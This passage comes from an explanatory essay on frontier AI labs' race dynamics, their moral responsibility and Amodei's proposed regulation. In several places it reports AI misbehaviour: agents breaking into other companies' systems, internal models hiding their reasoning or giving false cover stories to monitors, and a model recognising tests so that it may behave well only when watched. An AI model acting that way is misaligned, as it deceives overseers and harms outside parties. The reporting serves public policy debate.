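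Andrew Critch, another researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction, agrees in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that AGI is dangerous and that a safe first AGI would not be enough if the world let every other project continue. But he denies that the lab must therefore stop the others itself. Long before it has an AGI, the lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

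Critch also thinks that merely planning to act alone does harm. A lab that intends to hack its competitors or destroy their hardware must hire people who will accept that, and those people will find it hard to trust their neighbours or each other. Once the lab has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, and will race to build such a system first.

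The assurance game from the previous section shows how such fear could start a race. In that game, a careful lab with a fast rival got 0 points, and being careful was the better choice if the lab thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. Suppose the fast rival intends to destroy the loser's computers, so that the careful lab gets −3 instead. Being careful is then the better choice only if that probability is above 4 / (1 + 4), or 80 per cent. A lab that thought its rival was 60 per cent likely to be careful would have been careful before, but will now race.

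Defenders of pivotal acts answered that Critch had too much faith in everyone else. One reader objected under his post that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade humanity to do it. In another exchange, Critch replied that people who weigh only the act itself forget the fear and panic that the intention to carry it out would cause beforehand. Both points may be right. If governments will never act, a dangerous plan could still be better than none, but a plan that makes everyone race could bring on the disaster it was meant to prevent.

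Events since 2022 give Critch some support. By November 2026, a few months after the hacks by OpenAI's agents, members of Congress were proposing to ban AI that people cannot control. No lab had to destroy anyone's chips for this to happen. But Congress had not passed such a ban, and the proposals alone did not stop rivals from training models.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes instead to spread the work among many companies and states. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of much more secure computers, along with devices that could shut down the hardware of an AI that had escaped control. If several states and companies each built part of it, no single lab would have to make a sudden grab for power. Yudkowsky objected, asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He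 said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vagueness made Critch's plan sound gentler than it was.

A less drastic version of the argument from capability involves no attack on anyone. A reader of Critch's first post suggested that a safe leading AI could help develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers, and broker agreements between rivals. Its owner could also grow peacefully by selling a better product. The suggestion is close to Amodei's hope that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

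The suggestion works only if defence can keep up with attack. A defender has to protect every hospital and power station, because an attacker may need only one that is unprotected. The reader who made the suggestion conceded that attack is often easier, and that a cautious project might lose its lead to a less cautious one because safety takes time and money. Any plan that relies on an extremely powerful AI faces a further difficulty. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

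### One more careful lab

The labs that promised to be careful have so far also added competitors to the race. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to counter profit-seeking companies such as Google DeepMind, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which The American Conservative describes as "a more safety-focused alternative". In 2024 the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Microsoft has since formed a team that promises "humanist superintelligence" with safety guardrails, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

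The founders have given similar reasons. According to OpenAI's charter, reproduced on the web page *mission culture values*, the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic used a similar argument to justify competing with OpenAI. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the existing labs can use it again. Ten groups could each enter the race because they think they would be the most careful, and at least nine of them would be wrong.

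As a remedy, the charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A second careful lab could then add its staff and computers to the first. But the lab would have to decide that its rival was both careful enough and close enough to succeed, and a company with investors has a strong incentive to decide otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained competitors.

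Whether adding a careful lab helps depends on how it affects the others. The five imaginary labs from the first section each had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which made the overall chance about 41.0 per cent. If a sixth lab joins them with a chance of only 1 per cent, and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises to 41.5 per cent, because the sixth lab can also fail.

| Effect on the five existing labs | Each one's chance | Newcomer's chance | Overall chance |
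|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 10% | none | 41.0% |
| No effect | 10% | 1% | 41.5% |
| Newcomer sets a good example | 9% | 1% | 38.2% |
| Newcomer speeds up the race | 10.5% | 1% | 43.1% |
| No effect, and newcomer is no safer | 10% | 10% | 46.9% |

To make up for its own risk, the newcomer needs to lower the other labs' risk only slightly, from 10 per cent each to about 9.8. That is encouraging for Amodei's claim about Anthropic. But if the newcomer raises their risk by a similarly small amount, it makes matters worse. Its effect on its rivals matters much more than its own caution, unless it turns out not to be very cautious.

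Anthropic foresaw that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and it said in a 2023 statement that it must make every effort to prevent this. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time of the statement, Anthropic had begun releasing Claude because the best public models had nearly caught up. Anthropic had shown that it was willing to give up an early start. But one lab's restraint can do little by itself, since OpenAI started the commercial race anyway by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

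Critics say that Anthropic then joined in. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models, but that it then released some that advanced the frontier. In a comment on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a reader of the 2023 statement thought that the company's releases and its deals with large technology companies would probably lead to "an accelerated race". By November 2026 an Anthropic model led one of the main independent rankings.

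Defenders reply that the race would have happened regardless. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers would be building models for OpenAI or Google. Amodei adds that refusing to build AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The first argument is reasonable as a claim about marginal risk, but anyone selling a harmful product could say much the same about their competitors. It also gets harder to believe as a lab grows, because a lab at the front sets the pace that others have to match.

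Another reply is that a careful lab has to be close to the frontier in case safety turns out to be hard but possible, which is when such a lab would be most valuable. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three situations. If safety is easy, almost any competent lab will manage it, so a careful one matters less. If it takes a lot of scientific work, a careful lab can find safe methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the lab's task is to prove that and help stop development.

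In the worst case, nobody can make the technology safe, and the strategy could do serious harm because the lab would be helping to speed it up. Anthropic acknowledges that, until very powerful systems exist, such a world might look like one where safety is easy. Amodei says the company would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained why he expects to notice in time. By then, thousands of jobs and a great deal of money might depend on the company believing that AI can be built safely.

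### Who would control the winner?

If accidents were the only danger, it would be safest to have only one lab. In the invented example, a single careful lab would lower the overall chance of disaster to 1 per cent. But a lab that could stop every other lab, including those protected by governments, could also use that power for other purposes. People would have to trust that it wanted only to keep them safe, and that it would still want this after it had won.

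OpenAI's leaders reject this outcome. In their November appeal, they call for an industry with room for several successful companies rather than a race that ends with a "sole winner", and they argue that competition keeps power from becoming too concentrated. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman had warned in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He did not want any single lab or country to gain that much power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds that spreading power widely is also safer, because more people can then help build defences.

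OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this when several rivals are as strong as it is. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that people took similar remarks by Altman in August to be aimed at Amodei. The objection is still good, and it would apply equally to OpenAI if OpenAI were far ahead. But spreading power to guard against a dictator may make an accident more likely, because the more groups can build a very powerful system, the greater the chance that one of them builds it carelessly.

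Amodei can fairly reply that he isn't asking for that kind of power. The Race to the Top depends on rivals choosing to imitate a good example, and he wants the law to bind Anthropic along with everyone else. He has written that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a pivotal act than to setting a good example. It also follows that the version of the careful-lab strategy that gives the lab the least power to do harm is one in which it cannot secure the outcome alone.

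A lab can also try to limit its own leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its owners. Its stockholders elect its board jointly with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim when they put a nonprofit in charge. In 2019 executives who needed more capital added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's leaders later proposed to end that control, but the structure gave outsiders something to defend. Obsolete reported that more than 30 people, including former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI then said that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

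The problem remains if a government holds the power instead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Yudkowsky raised much the same concern in a question to Critch. Any arrangement strong enough to stop every reckless lab gives a great deal of power to a company, a state or a group of states. Courts and voters can at least take power back from an elected government, while a private lab with a decisive advantage might face no such check.

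## The case that each lab answers for what it builds

Some people judge a lab by what its own systems may do to others, whatever its rivals are doing. On this view, a lab that cannot make a system safe must stop building it, even if every other lab carries on. An engineer who knows that her bridge may collapse cannot justify opening it to traffic by saying that another firm would have built a worse one.

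A lab with this duty may still build whatever it can make safe, but the duty is very demanding for a company that aims to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Until somebody has such a plan, a lab that accepts the duty cannot build superintelligence.

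### The excuse that someone worse would build it

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had tried to explain why people who fear AI go on building it. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they conclude that they must do it themselves. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives his statement at length.

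The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples who will probably push the research faster.

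A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, seems bound to tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. He also thought George could not treat his deepest convictions as just another consideration to weigh against another chemist's zeal.

The argument from conscience fits an employee better than a company, which has no conscience. But a company also has a special connection to its own acts. If its system kills people, their families can fairly ask why the company built it, and "someone else would have" is a poor answer.

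It may still be a good answer to a question about the lab's marginal risk, which this formula gives:

marginal risk = H(own) − r × H(replacement)

H(own) is the expected harm from the lab's own system, r is the chance that someone replaces the lab if it stops, and H(replacement) is the expected harm from the replacement system.

Suppose a government will hire one company to supply an AI system to run its power grid. A careful lab's system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. A careless rival's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing the same accident, or 20 expected deaths. If the careful lab withdraws, the rival is 90 per cent likely to get the contract, so withdrawing leads to 0.9 × 20, or 18, expected deaths. The excuse holds here because the lab prevents eight deaths on average by taking the job.

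Now suppose only the careful lab knows how to build such a system, and the rival has a 30 per cent chance of working it out. The lab adds 10 − (0.3 × 20), or 4 expected deaths, so the excuse fails even though the rival is as careless as before. With these two systems, the excuse works only if the chance of replacement is above 50 per cent. If the lab's system were only slightly safer than the rival's, with 18 expected deaths against 20, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent.

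Frontier labs rarely compete for a single job, as George does. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would go on building the models it was already building. H(replacement) is only the extra harm that Anthropic's departure would cause. Suppose a rival's model will cause 20 expected deaths if the careful lab stays, and 23 if the lab leaves and the rival takes over its customers. The replacement's harm is then 3 expected deaths, so if the careful lab's own model will cause 10, the lab adds 7 by staying. It is easy to point to a reckless competitor and mistakenly count all 23.

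The same reasoning applies to benefits. A lab that denies responsibility for a disaster because a rival would have caused it anyway cannot take full credit for a new medicine, since the rival would probably have found that too.

### Who judges the numbers?

The lab usually makes these estimates itself, and it has an interest in how they come out. Small, honest errors can be enough to reverse the result. Suppose the true figures are 10 expected deaths from its own system, a 45 per cent chance of replacement and 20 expected deaths from the replacement. The lab then adds 10 − (0.45 × 20), or 1 expected death. If it underestimates the deaths from its own system by 20 per cent and overestimates the other two figures by 20 per cent each, it will get 8 − (0.54 × 24), or about −5, and conclude that it is saving five lives.

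Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, complains that chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest" decide which models to release. Coxon had less money at stake. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He thought people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, which implies that they set H(replacement) too high. But people who resign over a danger are a biased sample too, because those who find it less worrying tend to stay.

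Outside assessors could check a lab's estimate of its own system's risk. It is harder for them to check the chance that a rival would take the lab's place if it stopped, because that depends on rivals' capabilities and secret plans. A lab could at least say in advance how high that chance would have to be for it to continue. That would make it harder for the lab to raise its estimate later to fit a decision it had already made.

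### When nobody makes a difference

Employees have the further excuse that each of them does too little to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when a hundred such acts together do noticeable harm, each person who performs one has done a hundredth of it.

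If 1,000 people contribute equally to a model whose expected harm is 10,000 deaths, each is responsible for ten expected deaths. An employee who would never accept a job that killed ten people might accept this one without hesitating.

Derek Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances, in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics. A nuclear engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which is one expected death, though it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one person. By the same arithmetic, a researcher whose work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million adds about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

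These arguments do not rebut a lab's claim that the whole harm would happen without it. Parfit addressed that kind of claim by imagining two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If people were answerable only for the difference they made, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together harm the victim are the smallest group who could have spared him by all acting differently.

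In 1927 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held a railway liable for a fire that had merged with another before burning a man's property, even though either fire alone would have done the same damage. By the same reasoning, if two labs both release models that teach terrorists to make the same virus, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

Parfit's argument works against labs that make no difference, but less clearly against a lab that makes things better, like the careful bidder for the power grid. Anyone who thinks that lab should also refuse needs something closer to Williams's view that a person may have to refuse to do harm even when someone else will then do more harm. That view is much harder to accept when the difference is eight lives than when it is zero.

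### Many hands

Even if a lab is clearly to blame, it may be unclear which people inside it are responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to each government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson thought it was wrong to put all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision. He also objected to spreading it over the whole organisation, because then nobody in particular has to answer for the decision. He judged each official by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

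On Thompson's approach, several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. An engineer who knowingly skipped a test for a dangerous release is still responsible even if an executive approved it. A cook in the company canteen, who contributes little and knows nothing about the test, has a good excuse. Researchers who have seen a model deceive its monitors cannot plead ignorance, and there may be quite a few of them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some of the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given a false "cover story" for it. Thompson's approach suggests that the company should record who approved each release and who objected.

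Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, was more interested in what people should do next than in whom to blame. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) discusses clothes made in sweatshops. A shopper, a fashion brand and a factory owner may all follow the accepted rules and still, together, keep the bad conditions going. Courts are right to punish anyone who breaks the law, but this leaves the system in place. Under Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to the system shares a responsibility to change it, which they can do only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they gain from the system, their interest in changing it and how well they can organise.

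By these standards, a leading lab owes a great deal because it has a lot of power and makes a lot of money. A single employee has much less power, but employees can organise, as the signers of the 2026 petition did. Employees who resign remain responsible if they could still help to change the industry. Coxon seems to have thought something similar. He left AI altogether, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions".

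### Who wants labs to stop?

Some activists demand that a lab stop regardless of what the others do. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop immediately, without making this conditional on other labs. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office the same month, asked the company to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other major labs did so too. A lab in an assurance game could safely make that promise, because it would have to stop only if the others did.

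In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what many people had understood as a promise to pause on its own if it could not keep risks low. Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Others had expected Anthropic to break it, and were more upset that the company was not saying loudly that competition was forcing it to endanger everyone. Defenders answered that a lab should not commit in advance to a pause that might help only its less careful rivals.

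Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mint, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the race would eventually force it to cut corners.

Coxon only partly supports the view that a lab must stop alone. He thinks no company can responsibly build AGI without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί*, which relays his comments to The Wall Street Journal. It follows that a company without either should not build AGI. But he asked for agreements between the labs, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

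David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blamed the company's culture of rushing from one launch to the next, and thought new rules or laws would not be enough to fix it. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

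Under the replacement formula, these two resignations have different effects. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so if Anthropic replaced him with someone slightly worse at it, his departure slowed the company a little. Robinson's job was to examine what could go wrong. If his successor is less strict, his departure made OpenAI's launches a little more dangerous, at least before counting any effect his essay had. Someone who worries about AI therefore has a stronger reason to leave a capabilities job than a safety job, though safety staff may still have to leave if their work mainly makes a reckless company look careful.

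In November, Mills reported that some people inside the labs wanted companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought researchers could still find ways to control the models. Some suggested keeping the most powerful ones inside the companies. Her report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is good evidence that the disagreement exists. But she does not say how many people wanted training to stop, or whether they would want their own lab to stop if its rivals did not.

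An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. People who want AI development to stop hold a similar view. A model that escapes during a test can harm people who have never heard of it, so a lab does not meet its duty to them just by cancelling the release.

### Clean hands

The obvious reply is that a lab which stops alone avoids doing harm itself but makes the world no safer. Its customers move to a rival, its researchers find new jobs nearby, and a less cautious company builds the dangerous system a few months later. Glover discussed the opposite attitude as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist, who said that a brave person should refuse to take part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. This attitude is admirable in a novelist facing a dictatorship, but less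 clearly so in a company that could have prevented a disaster and chose only to take no part in it.

Supporters of stopping answer that refusal does affect what other people do, partly because it may inform them. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). After Mills's report in November, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

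It is hard to say how much of this was due to one man's refusal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, found that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown drove it further. The labs' agents had also broken into other companies' systems that summer. People who stayed in their jobs seem to have helped Coxon a good deal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

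A whole lab's refusal would be bigger news, but defenders of Anthropic's policy change doubt that people would take it as a warning. They expect that in a political climate like that of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

Refusal can also slow the field. One researcher's departure hardly matters, but a lab that lost several hundred at once could not replace them quickly, because experienced AI researchers are scarce. If a leading lab stopped, its rivals would have one fewer competitor to keep up with. This effect would be small if the lab's staff and the chips it had been using went to those rivals.

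Finally, stopping can make an agreement more credible. Suppose a lab in the assurance game will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. It puts the chance at 40 per cent, so it races. If the rival then gives up a year's revenue to hold back a model, the lab might raise its estimate to 60 per cent and hold back as well. A speech about safety would be less convincing, because a lab that meant to race could give the same speech. In a prisoner's dilemma, the sacrifice would not change the lab's choice, because racing would be better for it whatever its rival did. Defenders of Anthropic's change think some companies close behind the frontier are in that position and would treat a pause as an opportunity.

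A lab that leaves the race for good also has nothing left to offer in a negotiation. A lab might do better to pause for a fixed period and say what its rivals would have to do for it to extend the pause.

A careful lab can weigh these effects against the lives it saves by staying. The bidder for the power grid saved eight lives on average. Suppose an agreement among all the labs would save 100. If withdrawing made such an agreement more than eight percentage points more likely, the lab should withdraw, even though a worse company would probably get the contract. A large lab's withdrawal might have that much influence, but a small lab's probably would not, so a small lab would need some other reason to refuse.

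Williams did not think refusing was always right. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of the villagers if Jim shoots the other. Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it, though he denied that the answer was obvious. A lab that builds a dangerous system to stop someone else from building a worse one claims to be in Jim's position. But Jim can see the villagers and the soldiers' guns, while the lab has only its own estimate of what its competitors will do.

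## The case for government rules and wider social protection

Some people want to take that decision away from the lab through a law that binds every company building frontier AI, so that nobody's safety depends on one chief executive's guess about another. Others expect dangerous capabilities to reach careless or hostile people eventually, regardless of the law, and want hospitals, banks and software makers to be ready. Both groups think the labs cannot make AI safe, whether they act alone or together.

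### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed plan for binding rules comes from Amodei, who heads a lab that the rules would cover. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for the government to test frontier models as it tests aircraft, and to block unsafe ones. In November he went further and outlined a law with five principles.

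The first would require a company to assess a frontier model's risks whenever it started training the model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents, though it could keep sensitive details for regulators or independent evaluators, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July were being tested at the time, and a law about products on sale might not have covered that test. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

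Under the second principle, government agencies or private organisations they license would test every frontier model for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, or stop the company from training it or using it internally. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and investment, thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

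The third is embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a lab's safety practices work as the lab says they do. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A lab would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait considerably, and narrow exceptions would cover work such as safety, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though Amodei says it could grow.

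An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such a wait. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of the lab's research. During a wait, the lab continues its research with its older models. This table shows the day when it finishes each successor.

| Wait | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 |
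| 14 days | 120 | 187 | 224 | 246 |
| 60 days | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 |
| 90 days | 120 | 225 | 285 | 330 |

With no wait, the fourth model arrives 15 days after the third, which leaves little time to examine either. A 60-day wait doubles that gap to 30 days, while a 14-day wait extends it only to 22. But the gaps keep shrinking in every row. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a similar complaint about the real proposal, saying it would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". A lab might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them significant by itself.

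The fifth principle is pacing. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable, or blocking any model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds, which a regulator would set. Thresholds reward a lab for improving its safeguards, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful and careless labs equally.

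Rodriguez (2026), of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares thresholds to a rule that builders must prove a skyscraper safe before adding more floors. Any delay then lasts as long as the problem does. But proof of safety is hard to get. When outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so it may have behaved well because it was being tested. Thresholds also tend to apply only once a dangerous model exists and could be stolen.

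A limit on computing power doesn't depend on such tests, but it becomes less effective as engineers learn to do more with the same computing power. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, a model trained at the limit can do what would have required twice the limit a year earlier. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

### What the law already requires

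American law mostly makes labs publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

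New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic also supported a transparency law in Illinois, SB 315. Amodei says such laws were meant to let the public see risks as they emerged, so that lawmakers could later write stricter rules based on evidence.

The European Union's AI Act demands more. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. That would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation,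 a small sum for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing.

California's law cannot stop a lab from training a model, and neither that law nor the AI Act requires a lab to wait before using one model to build the next. Amodei's proposals would therefore add a good deal to these laws. He would also keep companies' existing liability for harm, but he thinks liability is not enough without regulation.

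Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As drafted, it would stop states from adding duties for developers in those areas. Trahan now wants states to be free to go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Amodei says he also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

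Companies that sell across the country reasonably object to 50 sets of rules. In a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, gave the example of one law that requires websites to verify users' ages and another that restricts the information they would need to do it. He said small firms suffer most. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, replied that Congress could solve the problem by matching the strongest state protections. That would satisfy both sides if Congress were willing. If it passed a weak law instead, states could not strengthen it. Under one proposal that restriction would last three years, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called "a lifetime in AI."

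In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue more broadly that Congress has built up a regulatory debt by stretching laws written for other industries to cover technology companies. They compare it to technical debt, which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline and so make later changes harder. They want a new expert agency. Amodei's plan needs one too, because somebody must set the thresholds and understand the tests.

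### Who should write the rules?

Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, was responding to the September essay's plan for governments and industry to set the pace of AI together, which he took to mean trusting the industry to regulate itself. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks he shouldn't set the pace. He argues that good intentions weaken under commercial pressure, and that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.

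His best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff, for similar work in the same office, will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on the company they are supposed to judge. He compares this to the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. Bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

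Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every lab, and two of his demands would constrain Anthropic. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own, and a government could stop the company from training a model. The question of evaluators' pay remains. Government could charge the labs a fee and hire the evaluators itself, much as the main regulator of America's national banks pays for its inspections. Evaluators could still leave to work for a lab, but the lab would not set their salaries until then.

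David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", because he expects models to queue for tests as American drivers queue for licences at the DMV.

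Fixed costs are a serious problem for small companies. If complying with a law costs every company $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $20 million loses half of it, while a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.05 per cent. In November Sacks attacked a proposal to apply safety rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. He said this threshold was about one-hundredth of the computation used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

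That is an argument for a higher threshold rather than for having no law. California's heaviest duties already apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers can't raise the threshold indefinitely, because models that need less computing power can also become dangerous. In early 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. Lawmakers might therefore base paperwork requirements on a company's revenue and safety testing requirements on what its model can do.

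Sacks also has a point about queues. Amodei himself writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants to speed that up. A delay that long would end frontier AI development in any country that imposed it. Licensing several private testers would shorten the queue. But if labs could choose and pay their own testers, they would have a reason to pick lenient ones, as in the Enron problem. A regulator could avoid this by assigning testers to labs.

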